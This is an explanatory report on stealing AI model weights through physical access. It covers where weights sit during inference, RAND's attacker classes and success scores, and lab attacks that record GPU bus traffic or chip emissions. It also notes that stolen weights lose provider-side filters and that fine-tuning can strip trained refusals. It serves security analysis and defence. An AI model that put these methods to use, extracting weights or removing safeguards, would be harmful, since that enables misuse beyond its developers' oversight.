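# Theft of AI model weights through physical access, and why stolen weights lose their safeguards

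## Where a model's weights are kept and who can reach the hardware

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them and has a description of how to combine them can run the model without its maker. Companies that keep their most capable models closed therefore sell access over the internet and do not release the weights. They do this partly to protect a large investment and partly to control what people may use the model for.

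Model weights are stored on physical machines, often in buildings that the developer does not own. A physical-access adversary is someone who can touch, open, attach measuring devices to, or carry off those machines. Such a person faces different obstacles from a hacker who breaks in over a network, which is the threat that discussions of weight theft usually address. How much a physical-access adversary could take depends first on where the weights are, and in what form, while the model is running.

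### Weights, architecture and inference

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. Text or images enter as numbers, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the final output. Training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Each connection's strength is a weight. Weights are only one kind of parameter, the general term for a model's learned numbers, but people who write about theft use "weights" for all of them, as the research organisation RAND does in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

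Nobody writes a model's weights by hand. The same numbers produce its ability to use French, its knowledge of chemistry and its refusals of certain requests, and none of these has a separate file.

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and the architecture turns that list into a working model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) defines the architecture as essentially the order and layout of the mathematical operations, such as matrix multiplications, that use the weights. RAND's researchers concluded that protecting the architecture is harder than protecting the weights and matters less. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, many employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway.

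Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It reads the model's weights but, unlike training, does not change them. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computer runs the network again for each new token.

Training a model costs far more than running it, which is much of the reason weights are worth stealing. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. Those models are old and prices have changed, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. The thief does need suitable hardware to run the model, and the largest models require much more than a desktop computer.

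### How large the weights are

The storage a model needs follows from one multiplication: the number of parameters times the bytes that each parameter takes up. In mid-2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. The bytes depend on how precisely the developer records each number. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe a shift in AI data centres from the 32-bit and 64-bit numbers of scientific computing to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit formats. Eight bits make a byte, so for a model with one trillion parameters in a 16-bit format:

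1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

An 8-bit format would halve that.

Two terabytes of weights are hard to steal over a network because they have to leave through connections that the defender can monitor or throttle. RAND counts the size of frontier models as a help to defenders for this reason. Size helps much less against someone in the building, because a portable drive can hold that much data. But that person needs a readable copy, and the weights are unreadable at some points as they move through the system.

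### From encrypted storage to accelerator memory

A finished model is first stored on disks that may belong to a cloud company. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the developer encrypts the weights before storing them and leaves the key with a separate key-management service, which releases it only to approved software. Someone who steals the disks then gets two terabytes of data that can't be read without the key. Any unencrypted copy is still exposed, however. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can undo the rest of the design, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways that weights get out.

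When the model goes into service, a host computer fetches the file. The host is a server with an ordinary processor and memory, and its main job is to feed the accelerators, the chips (GPUs, TPUs and others) that do the calculating. Usually, software on the host obtains the key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerators. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this last step, in which the weights move from the host's memory to the memory beside the accelerator across PCIe, the standard link between a computer's processor and its add-on devices. They cross that link unencrypted unless the operator has switched on special protections.

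Accelerator memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the accelerator. It is placed that close because inference reads the weights repeatedly. If the two-terabyte model used every weight for every token, generating ten tokens a second for one user would require moving twenty terabytes a second, far more than any disk or network link could carry. Real systems reduce this load by serving many users in one pass, and many models use only some of their weights for each token. Even then, only very fast memory close to the chip can supply the weights quickly enough.

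Jain and colleagues describe a deployed model's weights as loaded when the service starts, read at every pass through the network, and never modified while the service runs, which may be for millions of requests. During training, the weights change constantly and tend to stay within a few closely managed clusters. A deployed model is a much steadier target, because an observer who sees only some of its weights one day can collect more the next, and the parts will still fit together.

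In practice, the weights also have to be unencrypted while the chip computes with them. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting the accelerator's memory and decrypting each value on its way to the chip would add a prohibitive delay to every read. They report that the weights are stored unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) even on accelerators with confidential computing, the hardware features meant to keep a machine's operator from accessing the programs running on it. In their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for tamper protection around accelerator memory because data there is unencrypted during computation. They also note that the threat models of commercial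 accelerators exclude physical attacks.

An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) loses its contents without power, so a thief who unplugs a server and takes it away gets only what was stored on its disks. A single accelerator can also hold only a fraction of a very large model, so operators spread the weights over many chips. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes in its threat model that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. A thief who wants unencrypted weights therefore does best with access to a running machine, and preferably to all the machines that share the model.

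### Who can touch the machines

A company that rents its computing controls the software but not the hardware. Jain and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as developers in this position. The cloud company owns and operates the servers and the links between them, and the developer cannot audit everyone who comes near them. A developer may also have to trust several cloud companies, and a thief needs to breach only the least secure of their sites. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer with partnerships across Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it runs its models on chips of several designs.

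Data centre staff have the most regular access to the hardware. They visit the machines routinely because, according to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in installations of this size fails daily and sometimes hourly, and someone has to deal with the faulty parts. Guo and Tomlinson count employees, administrators and contractors as potential insider threats. Even small doubts about each person add up quickly in a large workforce. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, describes a thought experiment with fifty employees, each 98% certain not to steal. Assuming each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, the chance that none of them steals is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Nevo was talking about people with permission to read the weights, whereas being able to open a server does not by itself let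 a technician read its memory.

A data centre's operators know visiting maintenance contractors and vendors' engineers less well than their own staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a specially vetted employee escort every such visitor continuously and log everything the visitor does, and that even vetted staff enter the protected area only in pairs. They wrote these rules for the highest of RAND's five security levels, with the aim that developers could meet them by 2028 or 2029, and they acknowledge that some of their requirements depart significantly from current practice.

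Some customers run a model on their own premises. Banks, hospitals and government agencies may want this so that their data never leaves the building. But the customer then owns the server room, and one who wanted to steal the weights would have no guard to get past and no need to hurry. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss such installations, along with small "edge" sites that providers place near users to cut delays, as cases where a developer wants to deliver a working model without handing over its weights.

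Suppliers have access to the hardware earlier, before anyone loads a model onto it. Many people in many countries handle servers, accelerators and network equipment at this stage, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers, including states, target the components then to install backdoors. Someone who tampers with a board in a factory may never be in the same country as the weights.

Outright thieves must first get into the facility. RAND lists physical routes ranging from slipping past access controls to armed break-in to military takeover. Only some of RAND's five classes of attacker could attempt a military takeover.

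The government of the country where the hardware is kept can also be a threat. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret, but RAND adds that a developer will have a much harder time protecting its weights in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. Fences and badge readers are of little use against a government that can order the operator to open the door. This matters more as hardware spreads abroad, and elsiejang1 describes US export policy as moving towards selling complete AI systems, chips and models together, to other countries.

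Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and data-centre operators need protection from their tenants' code. Physical access threatens model owners most, because the operator can inspect their machines at any time and they can see very little of what the operator does.

### Other ways to get a model

A remote attacker exploits a software flaw or steals a password, then works through the network until he reaches a server that holds the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes a purely remote case, in which the attacker already controls the inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot plug in a USB drive and so must send everything out over the server's own connection. An attacker with physical access has nearly the opposite problem, since he can easily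 get the data off the site but may find it very hard to get it out of the machine in readable form.

Physical and remote access can overlap. RAND's physical category includes planting a small device that lets an attacker in remotely, and a bribed administrator may have both a badge and a password. Some attackers fit neither category, such as another customer of the same cloud company whose programs run on neighbouring hardware.

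Imitating a model is different from stealing its weights. In a distillation attack, as Guo and Tomlinson define it, someone sends a model large numbers of questions and uses the question and answer pairs to train a smaller, cheaper model that behaves like the original. The attacker never sees the original weights, and the new model may perform much worse. The attacker also has to send the questions through the provider's service, where the provider can notice the traffic and close the account. A thief who physically copies the weights gets the original model with its full capabilities, and the provider can't cut off access afterwards.

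### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers try to prevent harmful use of their models with two kinds of safeguards. A trained safeguard is a behaviour that training has put into the weights, such as refusing to help build a weapon. A provider-side safeguard is one that the provider runs outside the model, such as filtering questions and answers, monitoring for misuse, or banning accounts. Bengio and colleagues draw the same distinction between safeguards "baked into the model parameters" and external ones that monitor and control a system while people use it.

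A user who asks for something forbidden and gets a refusal usually cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request. The model's tendency to refuse is spread through the same terabytes of weights as everything else it learned, and moves with them from storage across the link into accelerator memory. The filters and monitoring are separate programs, often running on separate machines at the point where requests enter the data centre.

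Someone who copies the weights therefore gets the safeguards trained into the model but not those the provider runs around it. Nevo thought this left almost nothing to stop the thief, because monitoring no longer matters once the thief runs the model independently, and further training, or fine-tuning, can remove the model's refusals. In 2024, Nevo treated it as already known that fine-tuning could do this.

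## What security experts judge physical attackers able to do

Nevo's warning concerns someone who already has the weights. The 2024 RAND study he led also estimates which attackers could get them, and how. Its researchers asked security specialists what different kinds of attacker could do and turned the answers into scores. They did not try to steal a model or test any equipment.

### Why the weights are the prize

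RAND focused on the weights, rather than on an AI company's source code, training data or research ideas, because the weights are the product of every expensive part of making a model. Someone who steals them has to pay only to run the model. Reproducing GPT-4's weights would take thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU-year is one chip running for a year), a training set rumoured to exceed ten terabytes, and the developer's own improvements to the training process.

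By RAND's estimates, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the training figure leaves out talent and infrastructure, so a thief probably saves even more.

Rodriguez raised the objection that newer models soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo replied that this matters if the thief wants to compete economically, though even then the theft might give years of advantage. It matters much less if the thief wants the model for one harmful purpose, because a better model elsewhere does not make the stolen one less dangerous.

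RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, partly supports the objection. In it, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, matching a two-year-old model would take an eighth of the original computing. They also argue that stolen know-how can be more valuable in some respects than any single model, since it helps with building later ones. But thieves need computing, data and engineers to apply know-how, while they can use stolen weights immediately, so a wider range of thieves has reason to take weights.

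### How RAND produced its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior information security staff. Six were national security officials, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND did not recruit a separate group of hardware specialists, although some interviewees may have known hardware well.

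The researchers used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. The category for unauthorised physical access contains seven vectors. Side channels, in which information leaks from a device's physical behaviour, belong to a separate category that also covers wiretaps. Other categories cover stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, and bribery or blackmail of staff.

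RAND's researchers usually listed an attack vector because someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. They also included some that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. Their examples of physical attacks include robbers who incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data facility and took server equipment, and soldiers who broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. These cases show that people do force their way into data centres, but they are not evidence that an intruder could get a readable copy of a model out of a running machine.

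The experts first gave their own estimates. The researchers then showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some answered with ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are the researchers' estimates of the central opinion rather than true averages.

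RAND disregarded an expert's opinion when evidence directly contradicted it, for example when the expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had carried it out several times. This check mainly catches scores that are too low. A lack of known cases doesn't prove that a score is too high, because successful attackers may have kept quiet.

### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

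RAND grouped attackers by the resources available for a single operation and defined a security level (SL) for each group. The resource figures are rough upper limits.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
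| 3 | Crime syndicate, terrorist group, industrial spies, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The staffing and budget given for class 3 describe its criminal groups. An insider has far less of both but already has access to something sensitive. RAND put insiders and criminal groups in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment. States in classes 4 and 5 also have advantages that money alone doesn't buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred class 4 operations a year, whereas class 5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

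RAND matches each security level to a class of attacker, but its definitions become more cautious towards the top. A system at SL1 can probably stop class 1 attackers, and one at SL4 can probably stop most class 4 operations. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" class 5 operations. In 2024 the researchers thought nobody could yet achieve SL5.

RAND also listed sample measures for each level, as a benchmark and not a formal standard. For physical security, SL1 relies on the ordinary protections of a cloud provider's data centre. SL2 adds guards and a visitor log, and SL3 adds frequent searches for intruders and unauthorised devices. SL4 bans devices near the machines that hold the weights, and at SL5 nobody enters unsupervised.

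### The scores for physical attacks

A score of 1 means that an attack has up to a 20% chance of success. A 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80%, and a 5 means more than 80%. RAND gave these scores to the seven physical vectors and to side channels:

| Attack vector | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
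| Leaving malicious portable devices for staff to plug in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices in other places, such as employees' homes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls, such as digital locks and cameras | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Penetrating hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
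| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Criminals and insiders score well on the top three vectors, which mostly involve exploiting careless people and poorly guarded places, and score 1 on everything else. Even the most capable states score only 3 on penetrating hardware security, which means getting information out of a device built to resist tampering.

Five of these eight rows show a 1 for the first three classes and a higher score for states. Nine of the 38 vectors have that pattern in the score table, although RAND counts eight in its text. So physical attacks and side channels make up more than half of the methods that the experts think only states are likely to manage.

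RAND placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching attack. Side channels score 1 for every attacker class up to 3, so protection against them first appears at SL4. A developer who builds to SL3 therefore relies on the experts' judgment that criminals and insiders would rarely succeed with a side channel. If laboratory work showed that a small team with modest equipment could succeed, SL3 would have a gap.

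### What a score assumes

Each score is for one operation against one arbitrary target, which RAND told the experts to imagine as an average technology company with SL1 security. A frontier developer's data centre is probably better guarded, which would make the scores for getting into the building too high for it. But when an attack targets a particular defence, the experts had to assume that the target had it. The 3 for penetrating hardware security is therefore for an attack on specially protected equipment, while the 4 for direct physical access is for an attack on ordinary premises.

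An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a 60–80% chance of reaching a server is not the chance of stealing the model. Multiplying the scores for successive steps doesn't give the chance of a complete theft either, because each score already allows for whether the attacker could carry out the earlier steps.

RAND's scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to attack, which probably explains why military takeover is the lowest-scoring row in the table. The researchers write that a takeover would not be very difficult for an organisation with an army, since soldiers train for much harder targets, but that it would be enormously costly and likely to provoke retaliation. A government that did not fear retaliation would deserve a higher score than 2.

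Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance, five attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^5). This matters most for class 4, whose members have the resources to keep trying.

The scores are hardest to apply to people who already control the hardware, such as a cloud company or a customer who runs the model on its own premises. Most of the physical vectors are ways of reaching a machine, which these people don't need. They still have to get data out of the equipment, and the rows for hardware security and side channels come closest to measuring how hard that is. Even those scores may be too low for an owner, because they allow for the chance that an attacker never reaches the device. RAND has no row for an operator that steals from its own tenant. The closest row, for vendors with access to a developer's information,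 mainly covers outsiders who break into the vendor.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but much less about physical access, suppliers and human spies. RAND names side channels and access to large stocks of undisclosed software flaws as the two vectors on which opinions differed most. The experts also disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers. The least certain numbers in the table are therefore the 2 and the 3 at the end of the side-channel row. RAND published single scores without ranges, so a reader can't tell whether a 3 means that most experts said 3 or that some said 1 and others 5.

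RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through side channels, because the weights are so large and side channels carry so little information at a time. The researchers still counted side channels as a threat because they can expose smaller secrets, such as encryption keys. The 3 for class 5 therefore does not mean that a state has an even chance of reading out a whole model from a chip's emissions. However, the researchers thought that accelerators were more vulnerable than older kinds of hardware because accelerators are relatively new, and they expected more specialised attacks on AI systems in future.

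For the follow-up study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists in 2025 about protecting research ideas, this time including three in hardware security. The study found a similar split, which may stem from the specialists' backgrounds. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as shielding against side channels, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may have known of attacks they could not discuss, or they may have been used to working in shielded rooms and assumed that others should too, but no public evidence settles which.

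RAND thinks its scores are probably too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the researchers assume that states have methods unknown to outsiders. They also note that cost-based estimates can mislead, because a state that has already developed a technique can reuse it for much less than it cost to develop. These are good reasons to distrust a low score, but outsiders can't check them.

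Even well-run interviews can't establish whether someone can recover weights from a particular chip, how many they could recover, or how long it would take. Experts can guess, and interviewing more of them would refine the guesses, but answering these questions requires measurements on the equipment.

### Later assessments

A more alarming 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, concluded that neither AI companies nor their existing data centres could stop a state from stealing model weights. According to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, the brothers who wrote the study, spent a year on the research and visited a leading US technology company's data centre alongside former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. The brothers told TIME that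 even the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable.

A visit to a real site is closer to a test than an interview is, but little evidence from this one is public. The version of the study that TIME saw omitted the details of the attacks. Perrigo reports that the authors heard of one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a top US company's AI data centre, but he doesn't specify whether they took weights or whether anyone entered the building. The study's claim that a $20,000 attack could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year concerns sabotage rather than theft.

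The authors also cite a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses that would let a state steal weights, one of which had gone unaddressed for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, told Perrigo that US AI firms were badly outmatched by Chinese attackers. He argued that criminal gangs had already gained access to the chipmaker Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. This is a reason to worry about state attackers in general, but it adds little about what someone with physical access to the hardware could do.

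In their July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson name model theft as a major threat to AI data centres. They do not estimate how likely the threats they list are or which attackers could carry them out. They analyse only the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, buildings, supply chain and staff to separate work, so they describe weaknesses in the equipment but say little about how easily someone could get in.

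One of these is firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system on servers, accelerators and storage controllers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can evade many ordinary security controls and survive after the operator reinstalls the operating system or replaces a disk. Nevo had told Rodriguez and Harris two years earlier that GPU firmware, unlike much other firmware, usually goes unaudited.

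Attackers can also go through suppliers. According to Guo and Tomlinson, intense demand for AI hardware has produced a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. In 2024 RAND's experts scored attacks through the services and equipment that an organisation uses at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for the five classes of attacker. From class 3 upwards, those scores are at least as high as for any physical vector. But the category covers everything from office software to ventilation systems, and tampering with hardware is probably one of the harder attacks in it. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered hardware tampering much more difficult than software tampering for class 1 and 2 attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence.

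Guo and Tomlinson also describe a weakness in the accelerators. If the system does not properly clear an accelerator's memory when a task ends, the next customer to use the chip may be able to read data the previous customer left there. They do not estimate how often this happens or how much of a model someone could recover this way.

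## Laboratory tests of reading weights from ordinary hardware

Academic researchers have been testing ways to read model weights from hardware for several years, mostly on small devices they could buy and open. Hardware without special protection exposes weights in two ways. An attacker can observe the data directly while it moves between components or sits in memory, or record the physical traces a chip produces as it computes and infer which values it was using.

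Weights that cross an unencrypted link are the same bits the developer stored, so anyone who records all of them has an exact copy, however complicated the neural network is. The hard part is capturing every bit and working out which bits belong where.

Physical side channels, on which RAND's experts disagreed, reveal weights much less directly. A chip uses slightly more energy when more of its bits switch between 0 and 1, and its electromagnetic emissions change accordingly. Because the chip multiplies each weight by an input, the emissions depend slightly on the weight. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict how the emissions would vary for each value the weight might have, then check which prediction best matches the recorded emissions. A single recording is mostly noise, so the attacker needs thousands or millions of them and has to repeat the comparison for every weight. Cryptographers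 introduced side-channel analysis in the 1990s to recover secret keys from devices such as smart cards, and those keys are far shorter than a model's weights.

### Copying weights on their way to the chip

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) copied whole neural networks by recording the traffic between a host computer and its GPU. They considered the case of a company that sells its model inside a machine the customer keeps. They assumed that the host and the GPU were well protected, but that the link between them was unencrypted and the customer could open the machine to reach it.

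The researchers tested three consumer graphics cards and three small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and two for everyday objects. They recovered all of each model's weights and a functionally equivalent architecture from traffic recorded while the machine classified a single image. Most later studies assumed the attacker already knew the architecture. On 10,000 test images, the copies had the same accuracy as the originals (98.25%, 93.59% and 91.45%). Rebuilding each model took between 5 and 17 minutes. However, the researchers first had to work out Nvidia's undocumented data formats, and only 1–2% of the recorded traffic was useful.

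A model of about 500 megabytes was slightly more than Zhu and colleagues could record. They expected that better equipment, or recording the model in several parts, would solve this, but they tested neither. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example is 4,000 times larger than theirs. A frontier model's weights also travel over many links, and normally only when the service starts, so someone who began recording later would have to wait for a restart. These practical obstacles are serious, but they don't make the recorded bits less accurate.

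Encrypting the link would stop this attack. Zhu and colleagues suggested this in 2020 but noted that ordinary GPUs could not do it. Some of Nvidia's newer data-centre accelerators can, as part of confidential computing. In 2026, Jain and colleagues wrote that most inference still ran without this protection, which they said slows a service by roughly 10–20%. They counted Hermes among the continuing threats to deployed models. They also cited TunnelS, an attack that copied the contents of accelerator memory at high speed without interrupting the model. TunnelS relied on control of low-level software on another machine rather than physical contact, but a data centre's operator could have both.

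### A malicious circuit built into a chip

Someone who tampers with a chip before the victim buys it can make the device leak the model's weights. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious circuit that a chip's designer or manufacturer might add to a small wireless device. The circuit reads the weights from memory and hides them in the device's normal Wi-Fi transmissions. The thief needs to know the model's architecture and be within radio range, but never has to touch the device.

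Their five test models ranged from 61 kilobytes to 22 megabytes. At about 3,105 bytes a second, the rate the researchers calculated for a busy connection, sending one complete copy would take between 20 seconds and almost two hours. Every copy sent over a strong signal was as accurate as the original. With a weaker signal, transmission errors badly damaged all but the smallest model, and the thief would have to collect up to nine copies and compare them to correct the errors. Collecting nine copies of the largest model would take about 18 hours.

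The added circuit was hard to notice because it raised the share of the chip's logic in use only from 31% to 32% and did not measurably disturb normal communication. The prototype's boards were too small to hold an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They therefore demonstrated the hidden transmission on real hardware, but did not take weights from a working AI chip.

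At 3,105 bytes a second, two terabytes would take about twenty years to send. That rate applies only to this Wi-Fi channel, and data-centre servers normally communicate by cable. The study is most relevant to small models in cameras, phones and similar devices. For data centres, it mainly supports the general worry about suppliers, since a buyer without the chip's design files would be unlikely to find such a circuit.

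### Inferring weights from a chip's emissions

Researchers had already used side channels to recover weights from simple microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered them from GPUs, which are harder targets because they perform many calculations at once, and each adds noise to the others' emissions.

The team used two small Nvidia computers of the kind used in robots and smart cameras. They assumed an attacker who could open the device, knew the model's architecture and could observe the device processing known inputs. Their main target was an image classifier with millions of parameters. They recovered 9,564 parameters from its first two layers on one device and 316 from its first layer on the other, both well under 1% of the model.

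The extraction was slow. On the first device, recording took ten days, and the analysis then took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, analyzing a million weights would take one computer more than eleven years, although many computers could share the work. Horvath and colleagues, who presented their research at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, concluded that they lacked the computing resources to extract the full model but that a well-funded company or state would have them. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, but this does not help a developer when the attacker is a customer who has the device.

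*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a second study by several of the same researchers, improved the technique. It targeted the specialised circuits that perform most of the computation in modern AI models, whereas *BarraCUDA* had covered only a GPU's general-purpose circuits. By accounting for the calculations that a GPU does simultaneously, the researchers reduced the number of recordings needed from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a small Nvidia computer.

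The researchers also chose the network's inputs so that each result they examined depended on only one unknown weight. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because the model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. The researchers acknowledge that recovering every layer remains difficult even for image networks.

### First measurements on a language model

*Kraken* also includes the team's first observations on a language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, running on a desktop graphics card. This time they left the card intact and, from one metre away through glass, detected emissions that depended on the weights.

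Horvath and colleagues' attempt to recover weights was much narrower. They picked one weight in each of three parts of the model's first layer and assumed that they already knew the seven weights before it. Each target weight had 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They write that exploiting the leakage from this distance "is not yet practical". The experiment shows that a language model's weights affect what a GPU emits, but the method is of little use to an attacker if it requires already knowing seven of every eight weights.

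Later work on language models has pursued an easier target than the weights, the text that models read and write. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recorded physical signals from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, as it ran a one-billion-parameter Llama model. With 97.2% accuracy, they identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had just produced. They could also recover the general meaning of some users' prompts. This is a privacy problem for people who run models locally, but it isn't weight theft, and the researchers used the model's published weights to help interpret the recordings.

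### Why these results do not extend to frontier models

*BarraCUDA*'s authors expected that attacking more layers would not require more recordings. Three of them later helped to test this and found the opposite. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, report that no earlier side-channel attack had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model. They tried to do so in simulation, giving their imaginary attacker perfect recordings without any noise. They counted how many recordings he needed to build a copy as accurate as the original, and compared this with recovering an encryption key:

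| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key (AES) | 1 | 16 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 image classifier | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18, the deeper network, was far harder to copy. The failed attempt to copy it cost more than $5,000 in computing. For VGG-11, the number of recordings needed roughly doubled with each layer, from 500 for the second to 1,000 for the third and 2,000 for the fourth.

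One cause is rounding. A network adds up long series of products, each a weight times an input, and a 16-bit format keeps only about three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, the numbers it can represent are about 0.008 apart, so adding a product of 0.001 to a running total of 10 leaves the total unchanged, and the emissions from that addition carry no information about the weight. As the total grows, more possible values of a weight produce identical results.

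The values passed between layers also vary less deeper in the network. An image classifier gradually discards detail, so many different photographs of the same kind of object produce similar values in its later layers. The attacker needs variety because he identifies a weight by seeing how the emissions change from one input to the next. He also has to calculate each layer's inputs from the weights he has already recovered, so earlier mistakes can spoil later guesses.

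Realistic noise made the attack much less accurate. Qaiss and colleagues first reproduced the *BarraCUDA* conditions, including random weights and an attacker who always knew the correct earlier values. With noise adjusted to match the original measurements and about 12 million recordings, the simulated attacker recovered 86% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of those tested in the second. When they switched to a trained model and made the attacker rely on his own earlier guesses, his success rate fell to 34% in the first layer and under 2% in the second. *BarraCUDA* showed that GPUs leak weights, but under much easier conditions than a thief would face.

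The authors conclude that their techniques are unlikely to work on large language models. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. If the number of recordings needed kept doubling with each layer, reaching the last layer would take about 10^31 recordings, but nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far. All the networks in the simulation were image classifiers using 16-bit floating-point numbers. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that models using whole numbers may be easier to attack, which could matter as data centres move to 8-bit formats. A different technique might also avoid the need for more recordings at each deeper layer.

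A data-centre GPU has many more processing units than the small devices in these tests, and *BarraCUDA* predicts that an attack would take more effort as that number rises. If a model were spread over many accelerators, an attacker would have to measure every chip that held part of it, in a crowded building, while the chips served other customers. Serving several requests together may not protect the weights much, however. In *BarraCUDA*'s tests, when a device processed 16 inputs at once instead of one, the number of recordings needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000.

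These experiments therefore give little reason to raise RAND's low side-channel scores for criminals and insiders, at least for stealing a whole frontier model. They are less reassuring about unencrypted links, because recording a link does not become less accurate when a model has more layers. To steal a larger model this way, a thief would mainly have to capture more data from more places.

### Stealing only part of a model

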